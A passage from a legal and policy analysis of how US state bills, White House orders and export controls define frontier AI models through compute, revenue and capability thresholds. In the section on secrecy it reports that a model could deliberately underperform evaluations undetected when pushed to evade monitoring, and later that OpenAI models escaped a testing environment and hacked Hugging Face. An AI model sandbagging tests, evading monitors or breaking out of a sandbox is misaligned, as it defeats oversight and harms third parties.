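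The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited this power in two ways. First, the regulator had to follow technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to target the models most likely to enable critical harms. Second, only the legislature could change the $100 million test. If the regulator had lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a run of that size would still have fallen outside the law because it would have cost about $7 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, only an increase to well above 10^26 would have had any effect.

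The committee also changed the rule for companies that train another developer's model further. The June text made such a company responsible for the result if it used more than 25% of the original training compute, which is close to the one-third rule the European Commission adopted a year later. The committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but doubted whether any threshold that high made sense. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, but OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change how a model behaves. Below the threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible even if another company had altered the model a great deal.

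August amendments moved the power to update the threshold from a proposed new regulator to the existing Government Operations Agency, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The California Legislature's final text required approval from a new Board of Frontier Models and kept the original numbers in force until the agency adopted others. NetChoice still objected to the agency's power over the definition, saying the guidance for using that power was ambiguous.

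In his veto message, Newsom criticised the focus on the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. The cost test, which reassured startups, had made this problem worse because it exempted any model that was cheap to train, even a dangerous one.

### SB 53 and the states that followed

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets one threshold for models and another for companies. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts training one is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing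 catastrophic risks and report on its assessments of them.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to an earlier version of SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups. That version also let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this power among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

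The statute tells the department to consider how early and easily developers can determine whether the law covers them, preferably before training, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour a fixed compute threshold. A comparison with rival models would do badly on all of them unless an official body published the result in advance.

This legal definition is clear, but it differs from the ordinary meaning of "frontier". In its analysis, the committee names Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a modern frontier model, although Epoch AI estimates that it took only about a third of the compute in the bill's threshold. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

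Revenue is a convenient trigger because companies already measure it, and a developer cannot lower it by underperforming on a test. Counting affiliates' revenue also makes the threshold harder to avoid by moving a model into a subsidiary. But a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, it would owe only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A revenue test also covers any of a large company's models that exceed the compute threshold, even those far from the frontier.

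New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. The distillation clause compared models indirectly, because a distilled model's status depended on its relationship to a larger one, without a test of whether the two were equally capable.

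The distillation clause's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have produced a "frontier model" without becoming a large developer. The clause also covered only models distilled from one that met the main compute test, which would have excluded a model distilled from another distilled model. It would also have been difficult to enforce, because the state would have had to prove whose outputs a developer had used.

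In March 2026, amendments removed the distillation clause and the cost floor and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Without the floor, a model above 10^26 FLOP remains in the definition however cheap it becomes. Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315. The table compares the main state definitions.

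| | Compute threshold | Other tests | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | 10^26 | Or expected performance like that of a 10^26 model in 2024 | The threshold falls as training becomes more efficient |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | 10^26 | And over $100 million in computing | An agency updates the compute figure from 2027 |
| SB 53 (law) | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | The legislature decides after annual recommendations |
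| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | And over $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model | New legislation |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 (law) | 10^26 | California's language | New legislation |
| SB 315, Illinois (law) | 10^26 | California's language | New legislation |

Shared wording keeps developers from having to classify the same model differently in each state. It also makes the threshold harder to correct. If California's department recommended a new threshold and the legislature adopted it, New York and Illinois would have to amend their own laws or the definitions would diverge.

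### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals were pending in early December 2026, and none had become law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, uses California's definition. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and spending. The spending test covers well-funded laboratories with few customers, which a revenue test would miss. Using several tiers also makes the increase in duties at each threshold smaller, although each added threshold gives companies a new reason to stay just below it.

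Anthropic had supported SB 53, which sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It then published a policy framework in June 2026 and a draft bill in October 2026, proposing a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks objects that this would cover startups. A training run of that size cost about $7 million in 2024, which many venture-backed companies can afford. A startup that continues training an open-weight model could reach the threshold even sooner if the law counted the original developer's compute.

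Anthropic's framework also has a test of the developer's revenue and spending, so a startup would not have the framework's duties just because it trained one model above 10^25 FLOP. This largely answers Sacks as long as the financial thresholds are high enough, since the compute threshold then only determines which of a large company's models count. A startup that expects to grow may still have to plan for the duties well before it reaches the financial thresholds. The financial test also exempts small companies with dangerous models, as SB 53's revenue test does for its strictest duties.

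The framework also includes a comparison, in a separate duty for models that are materially more capable than the developer's own earlier ones. This kind of reference point moves, but the developer can apply it without information about its competitors, and a rival's release cannot change the developer's duties.

Comparing a model only with its developer's earlier models does not show which models are the most capable overall. Suppose a leading laboratory's model scores 160 on a general index and its next one scores 162, while a smaller rival moves from 120 to 140. If "materially more capable" means a gain of at least 10 points, the duty applies only to the rival, although the leader's new model is the most capable in the world. This makes sense if the aim is to make developers look for abilities that are new to them, but it would be a poor way to decide which models need the strongest safeguards.

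The duty also gives developers an incentive to release improvements in small steps. Five updates of four points each add up to 20 points, but none of them is material on its own. Drafters can prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the last one that went through the full assessment.

### The case for a moving definition

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, argued that legal definitions of frontier models should evolve with the technology. It sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order, and expects it to cover far more models than its drafters intended. The institute compares the resulting paperwork to a tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and fears that it will make rules meant for exceptional cases less focused.

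Like other critics of compute thresholds, the institute cites distillation and reasoning models. It adds that developers can shrink a model by removing less important parts (pruning) or storing its parameters with less precision (quantization). The smaller model costs less to run and keeps much of the original's ability.

The institute proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a "dynamic definition" with help from the private sector. The definition would depend on capabilities relevant to the risks in question, and the Center would update it regularly. The institute cites the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as a precedent.

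The institute wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities but also to cover only a "relatively small number" of models, and these aims can conflict. If fifty models could help a novice build a biological weapon, a definition based on that capability should cover all fifty. A comparison with the most advanced models would keep the number small by excluding most of them. Congress would have to tell the Center which aim takes priority, and that choice would affect developers far more than the choice of benchmarks.

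### Fair notice

The US Constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they must do. A vague comparison with the market can fail this test, as the Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). An Oklahoma law required contractors on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. The Court found that contractors could not know what wage would satisfy the law. Pay varied with the time, the work and the worker, so there was no single current rate, and the boundaries of a locality were unclear.

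A duty for models that match "the most advanced models" has similar gaps if the law does not specify the measure, margin and date. But *Connally* involved criminal penalties, for which courts demand more precision. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation can be less precise, partly because businesses can be expected to study the rules and may be able to ask the regulator for clarification. A comparison clause would be easier to combine with the civil penalties in SB 53 than with the early version of SB 1047, which required developers to certify their exemptions under penalty of perjury.

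A moving reference also raises a problem of timing. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. A developer could make a similar argument if a law punished it for breaching a duty it could not have known about, which might happen if the reference depended on a competitor's secret test results. Publishing the threshold before it takes effect would solve most of this problem.

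### Delegation to an agency

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law, but the courts limit how it does so. *Legal Considerations* applies these limits to a hypothetical federal version of the May 2024 text of SB 1047. The statute would cover models that perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and an agency would presumably want to publish the equivalent amount of compute for each year. If the statute did not expressly give it that power, a developer could challenge the number in court, and the judge would no longer have to defer to the agency's reading of the statute.

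A dispute about electric motors shows what could happen. A federal energy law regulates "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because the law was ambiguous and the department's interpretation was reasonable. After the 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, a court would probably decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

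Express permission can also be too narrow. If Congress authorised an agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency might not be able to switch to capability tests when a new training method made compute a poor guide. *Legal Considerations* warns that very broad permission is risky too under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. Suddenly extending a licensing system to a whole new type of AI might be such a decision.

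The nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its power to legislate, is less of an obstacle for now. A statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test that would require Congress to make all the relevant policy decisions itself. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the existing test and upheld a programme in which an agency sets the fees that telephone companies pay into a subsidy fund. An instruction to cover the models most likely to enable mass casualties would probably be specific enough.

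### When other companies' products change the law's reach

When a threshold is tied to the current frontier, private companies determine how it moves. If a leading laboratory trains a much larger model, its rivals may gain or lose legal duties without a legislative vote or agency decision. Courts have dealt with comparable arrangements in other fields.

A legislature can sometimes adopt another government's rules, including future changes to them. Federal law applies state criminal law on military bases and other federal land if Congress has not created its own offence. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld this even for state laws passed after the federal one, reasoning that Congress had itself chosen to keep federal law there consistent with state law.

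Courts are more suspicious when private competitors make the rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that these producers' interests could conflict with those of the competitors they would bind. A law that let leading AI laboratories vote on the threshold for everyone else would be open to the same objection.

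Nobody votes when a rule uses a comparison with the leading model, though. Such a rule resembles the pay rule in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Firefighters in the city of Alhambra proposed an ordinance that would pay them at least the average of what firefighters earned in the city and county of Los Angeles, so future pay decisions in Los Angeles would change Alhambra's obligations. The California Supreme Court allowed the ordinance because it settled the basic policy, and because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much. Los Angeles officials would be negotiating over their own budget and had no reason to think about Alhambra.

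State courts have differed on whether a law can adopt future editions of a privately written standard. In *State v. Wakeen* (1953), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a law that defined drugs using the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a privately compiled reference work, including its later editions, partly because the compilers wrote it for their own purposes rather than to complete Wisconsin's law. But in *Hillman v. Northern Wasco County People's Utility District* (1958), the Oregon Supreme Court would not let the state automatically adopt future editions of a private electrical code.

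These cases suggest that a comparison clause could survive if the legislature chose the reference, the measure and the margin itself. Congress has already tied some emission limits to the performance of the best existing plants. A leading laboratory usually trains a larger model to make a better product, much as Los Angeles in *Kugler* set wages to run its own fire department. The argument is weaker if the laboratory can benefit from moving the threshold, for example by freeing its own mid-sized models from duties, because a developer could then argue that the clause resembled the law in *Carter* more than the one in *Kugler*.

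Drafters can reduce this risk by having an agency verify the leading model's figures and issue the threshold. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company prepared the financial projections behind the fees, but the Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation because the agency retained the final decision. Agency involvement would bring back the delays of rulemaking. According to *Legal Considerations*, Congress can shorten those delays by setting a deadline or limiting public comment. A shorter process would be easiest to justify for a threshold set by formula, such as a tenth of the largest training run, because the agency would only have to check one figure and divide it by ten.

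## White House definitions, from the 2023 commitments to the classified threshold of 2026

Several bills in Congress would define frontier models, but none has become law. Meanwhile, the White House has written its own definitions. In July 2023 it compared new models with the best ones on the market. That October it set a compute threshold, and in June 2026 it ordered a threshold based on classified tests.

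### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to publish reports on what the models could do. Commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". The document explained this as more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

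The named models were examples of the frontier that a new model had to surpass to be covered. On the day of signing, the commitments about particular models therefore applied to no model on the market, not even GPT-4 or Claude 2.

The scope of the 2023 commitments after better models appeared depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the list is a fixed reference, and the scope has grown with every model that overtook GPT-4. Under that reading, it probably included even small models such as Microsoft's Phi-4 by the end of 2024.

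If "current" is judged at the date of each new model, only a model more powerful than everything already released is in scope. This is narrower than the EU's definition, which includes models that match the leaders. A company that always came second would never have a model in scope, and if two laboratories released equally powerful models a week apart, only the first would count. The second reading seems more natural, because the document presents its list as examples of released models. But the document did not specify how to measure power or who would do so, so the companies could choose the reading they preferred.

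### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 dropped the comparison with other models. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" and defined it twice, as *Legal Considerations* explains. Under the first definition, a model had to meet four conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally without human labels;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
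- it was applicable in a wide range of contexts;
- it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

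This definition does not move with the frontier, because the fourth condition depends only on what the model itself can do. But the other conditions would exclude a model with eight billion parameters, however dangerous it was, and a specialised biology tool, because its training data is too narrow.

The second definition was a placeholder. The order required companies to report to the government on their training plans, security and safety test results, and directed the Department of Commerce to define which models this applied to and to update the definition regularly. Until the department issued its definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

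A compute threshold replaced the ability test for reporting. The duty covered a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations but not a model trained with 9 × 10^25 that could help make a weapon. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is less absolute because the Commission can also designate models below it.

The order doesn't explain why it used a number, but the reason may be that the reporting duty covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. A company therefore had to know whether the duty applied before the model existed, when it could estimate compute but couldn't test what the model would do. *Legal Considerations* adds that the first definition relies on subjective evaluations, whereas a laboratory can check a compute figure itself.

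President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which ended both definitions, the reporting duty and the instruction to replace the placeholder. The Department of Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. Grok 3, the first model publicly known to have passed 10^26, came out a month after the revocation. As far as is publicly known, the federal threshold therefore never applied to a model on the market, although xAI may have owed a report while it was training Grok 3. The number remained in use in state law, and the government kept testing some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

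### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity abilities, in April 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Mythos led to the new order. Trump at first declined to sign a draft that gave the government 90 days of access to new models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change in the version he signed on 2 June was to shorten this period to 30 days.

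That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified government systems. The three agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

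The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners.

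The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers a government benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. A hacking test measures the danger of hacking more directly than training compute does, but it measures only that danger. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it could help a novice make a pathogen.

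Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August and previewed it to selected companies three days later. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it describes a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. "State-of-the-art" restores the comparison that Biden's order had dropped. If a model must meet both conditions, one that can break into well-protected networks could leave the category just because better models appeared. Officials could avoid this by treating every model above the classified threshold as state of the art, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

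| | July 2023 commitments | Order of October 2023 (placeholder) | Order of June 2026 | Framework of August 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The best released models | Nothing | Not public | "State-of-the-art" models |
| Measure | "More powerful", with no definition | Training compute | Classified hacking tests | Capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition |
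| Threshold | Anything above the frontier | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Classified | Not public |
| Who decides | Not specified | The developer, by counting | The director of the NSA | Various officials conduct the review |
| Can a developer know before training? | Rarely | Yes | Only if officials share the threshold | Only that open models are exempt |

### What a developer outside the meetings can know

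A startup that was not at the August meeting might plan to release a closed model that is good at programming. It would know that it meets the first condition, because it keeps the model's weights private. It could compare the model with its rivals on public benchmarks, but it wouldn't know which benchmarks count or how close to the leader the model must be. It could also run public hacking tests, but it couldn't convert the results into a score on the government's test.

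The startup may not be able to find out the threshold either. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine points out that officials could widen or narrow the scope of the review without public notice, so even if the startup learned the threshold, it might soon change.

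Two earlier cases give the startup a little guidance. The administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June and reviewed its successor, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September. If the startup's model is clearly better at hacking than Astra, the startup should expect to be covered. If the model falls between the two, the startup can't be sure, because GPT-5.6 predates the framework and may no longer be state of the art. A model well below both is probably not covered, since Axios' sources expect the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

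The order allows the startup to ask the government, but the framework that explains whom to ask and what would happen to the model in the meantime is unpublished. During the review, the model reportedly has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees have only limited access to it. A startup with one important model might be reluctant to volunteer for that without knowing whether it needs to.

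*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the meeting, that some companies that attended felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to a framework that will change with the technology. Officials also said they were considering adding open-weight models, so the exemption may not last. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models.

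### What difference a voluntary scheme makes

On paper, this uncertainty matters little if the scheme is voluntary. A startup that guesses wrong breaks no law and pays no fine, so the constitutional requirement of fair notice does not apply. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute to support it, and the order does not invoke one.

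This assumes that developers are free to refuse, which the events of June put in doubt. Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

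The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded from these events that the order had in effect created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, usually on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The events happened before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of the administration's leverage than of how the framework operates. A company that had watched them would still think carefully before declining a review.

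If refusing is risky, a voluntary scheme can leave a developer worse off than a vague statute would. A company can challenge a statute in court, but the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, and a company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the approvals in June as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

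### Reasons for and against secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and point out that the framework is still evolving. The best argument for secrecy is that if the government published its hacking tasks, a developer could train a model to fail them, or stop improving the model just before it reached the threshold. The tasks might also be useful to attackers. Classifying them prevents all of this, or at least makes it much harder.

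However, a model can do badly on anything that resembles a hacking test without knowing the questions in advance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A developer that wanted to stay below a secret threshold could train its model to be weak at hacking tasks in general.

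A developer might also work out the threshold from the government's answers. Suppose a laboratory saves 100 versions of a model during training, each better at hacking than the one before, and asks officials whether the middle one is covered. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers are enough to find the first version that qualifies. Officials have made this harder by asking for models that are as close to release as possible. But a company that submits several models a year will gradually learn roughly where the threshold is, which a newcomer won't know.

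This adds to the largest companies' existing advantage. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, while the White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House in September to publish the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

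The large companies also bear most of the burden. A review can take up to 30 days and restricts their own use of the model, while a competitor below the threshold can release immediately. Whether the large companies gain overall may depend on their customers. Smaller laboratories told Nolan they worried that buyers would prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

Secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a model as a "trusted partner" and refuses it to the other. Outsiders could not rule this out without seeing the list of partners. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested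 the framework under freedom of information law, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

In Mitchell's article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. The order classifies only the testing process. OpenAI's safety framework shows how to describe a threshold without revealing the test. It rates a model "Critical" if, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The White House could publish a similar description, together with the review procedure and a way to contest a designation. Developers near the threshold would still have to ask whether they met it, but most others could work out their status, and the test questions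 would remain secret.

### Open models and unreleased models

The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with the framework's purpose. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the government cannot get them back, so a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exemption also covers the models that worry Washington most, which Nolan identifies as those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would probably not join a voluntary American review anyway, and requiring it only of American open-weight developers would put them at a disadvantage. But if open models continue to trail the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, models as capable as today's leaders will be freely available by mid-2027 without review under the framework.

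Another gap is that a review shortly before launch comes too late to prevent an accident during development, even if the threshold is set correctly. In July, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days.

### How the government has used the framework since August

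GPT-6 Astra's review appears to be the only one that a company has publicly confirmed. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the voluntary review a "productive process" and said "we of course did it." OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. It isn't publicly clear whether the NSA's director formally designated Astra as a covered model, how long the review took or whether it changed anything about the release. It also isn't clear whether later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, went through the same process.

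The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. By then the White House had added a second voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

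The joint commitment is nonbinding and applies only to the companies that signed it, so each company knows it is covered without measuring a model. A new laboratory with an equally dangerous model is not covered until it signs.

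## Export controls set by what rivals and open models can already do

An export control restricts the transfer of a product to other countries, usually to keep it from a foreign military. It achieves little if the buyer can get something equally good elsewhere, so officials have often set controls by comparing a product with what rivals already have. The United States did this with computers in the 1990s, abandoned the approach with AI chips in 2022, and wrote a version of it into a rule on AI models in January 2025. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company based its main defence on the same comparison.

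### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States set its limits on computer exports in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Until 1994 any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration then raised the figure to 1,500, and from January 1996 it set different limits for different groups of countries. For one group of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, the limit also depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The table shows the level above which an exporter needed a licence.

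| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years because ordinary machines kept reaching it. A 1997 law delayed some increases by 180 days, and in the autumn of 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer exceeded a limit of 2,000 that still applied to some exports. Apple ran a television advertisement about this that showed the machine surrounded by tanks.

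The reasoning behind the 1996 limits came largely from *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The study tied the lower bound for any threshold to the most powerful system that governments could not in practice control. A threshold below that level burdens exporters without keeping the machines from anyone, while a higher one is justified only if some important military use needs a faster machine than those governments cannot control.

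Whether governments could control a machine depended on how companies sold and maintained it. Officials could track a few large machines that the manufacturer installed and serviced, but not thousands of small, cheap ones that dealers resold, especially if owners could make them faster by adding processors. In 1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. The administration chose 7,000 as the limit for civilian buyers.

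One weakness of this benchmark is that American sales helped to raise it. Each increase in the threshold let manufacturers sell more machines in the next class up, and once enough were in circulation, officials had to treat that class as uncontrollable too. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected in 1998 that the study offered little evidence for its claims about availability. It also found that nobody had properly assessed what countries of concern could do with the faster machines.

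Keeping the limits low would also have had a drawback. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column by the former export control official William Reinsch, lists high-performance computers among the products for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to switch to foreign alternatives.

### Fixed chip limits and a proposed rolling threshold

For years American policy on chips followed what officials called a "sliding scale". Rivals could buy better technology over time as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

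Three weeks later the Commerce Department set fixed limits on the AI chips that companies could sell to China. The main limit was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the limit.

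The limit stayed fixed while chips improved, so it permitted a shrinking share of the best available performance. A score of 4,800 is 96% of the A100's, about 30% of the later H100's and 13% of the B200's. A sliding scale would have kept that share roughly constant.

Nvidia adapted to the limits quickly. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 limited to 400. The government dropped that condition in 2023 and added limits on performance relative to the chip's area. The resulting thresholds appear in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. One threshold applies to chips with a performance score of at least 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored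 2,368.

In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. His argument follows the logic of the sliding scale because it judges the chip by how it compares with Nvidia's better ones.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that year, under which American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than the best that Chinese companies mass-produce. He also wanted to hold China's total AI computing power to about a tenth of America's. Unlike the sliding scale, which follows American progress, his threshold would follow China's. If Nvidia doubled the speed of its best chip and Huawei's chips did not improve, the limit would stay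 the same.

Officials would have to decide which Chinese chip is the best and whether its maker can produce it in volume, and Chinese companies have good reason to keep that information secret. Officials would also have to choose how to compare chips. Nvidia's H20 is far below Huawei's Ascend 910C on the performance score, but it reads data from memory faster, which matters a great deal for running large models. Under a rolling threshold, if Huawei mass-produced a better chip, Nvidia could sell a better one in China too, and Huawei would lose part of the advantage it had just gained.

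The rules in force in December 2026 still use fixed numbers, though officials choose them with such comparisons in mind. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider China licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000, which include Nvidia's H200 but not the B200. Since 19 November another rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

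### The Diffusion rule's threshold for model weights

The Biden administration published the Diffusion rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. Besides extending the chip controls to the whole world, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Those based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could have used an exception for most destinations if they met security conditions. Customers anywhere could still have used the models over the internet, because the rule's model controls covered only the weights.

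The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10^26 for a reason close to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's. It explained that controls on smaller models would have been ineffective because developers already stored the weights of such models all over the world and foreign companies offered similar ones. It also expected models above 10^26 to make dangerous activities much easier. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model above that threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model of any kind met it.

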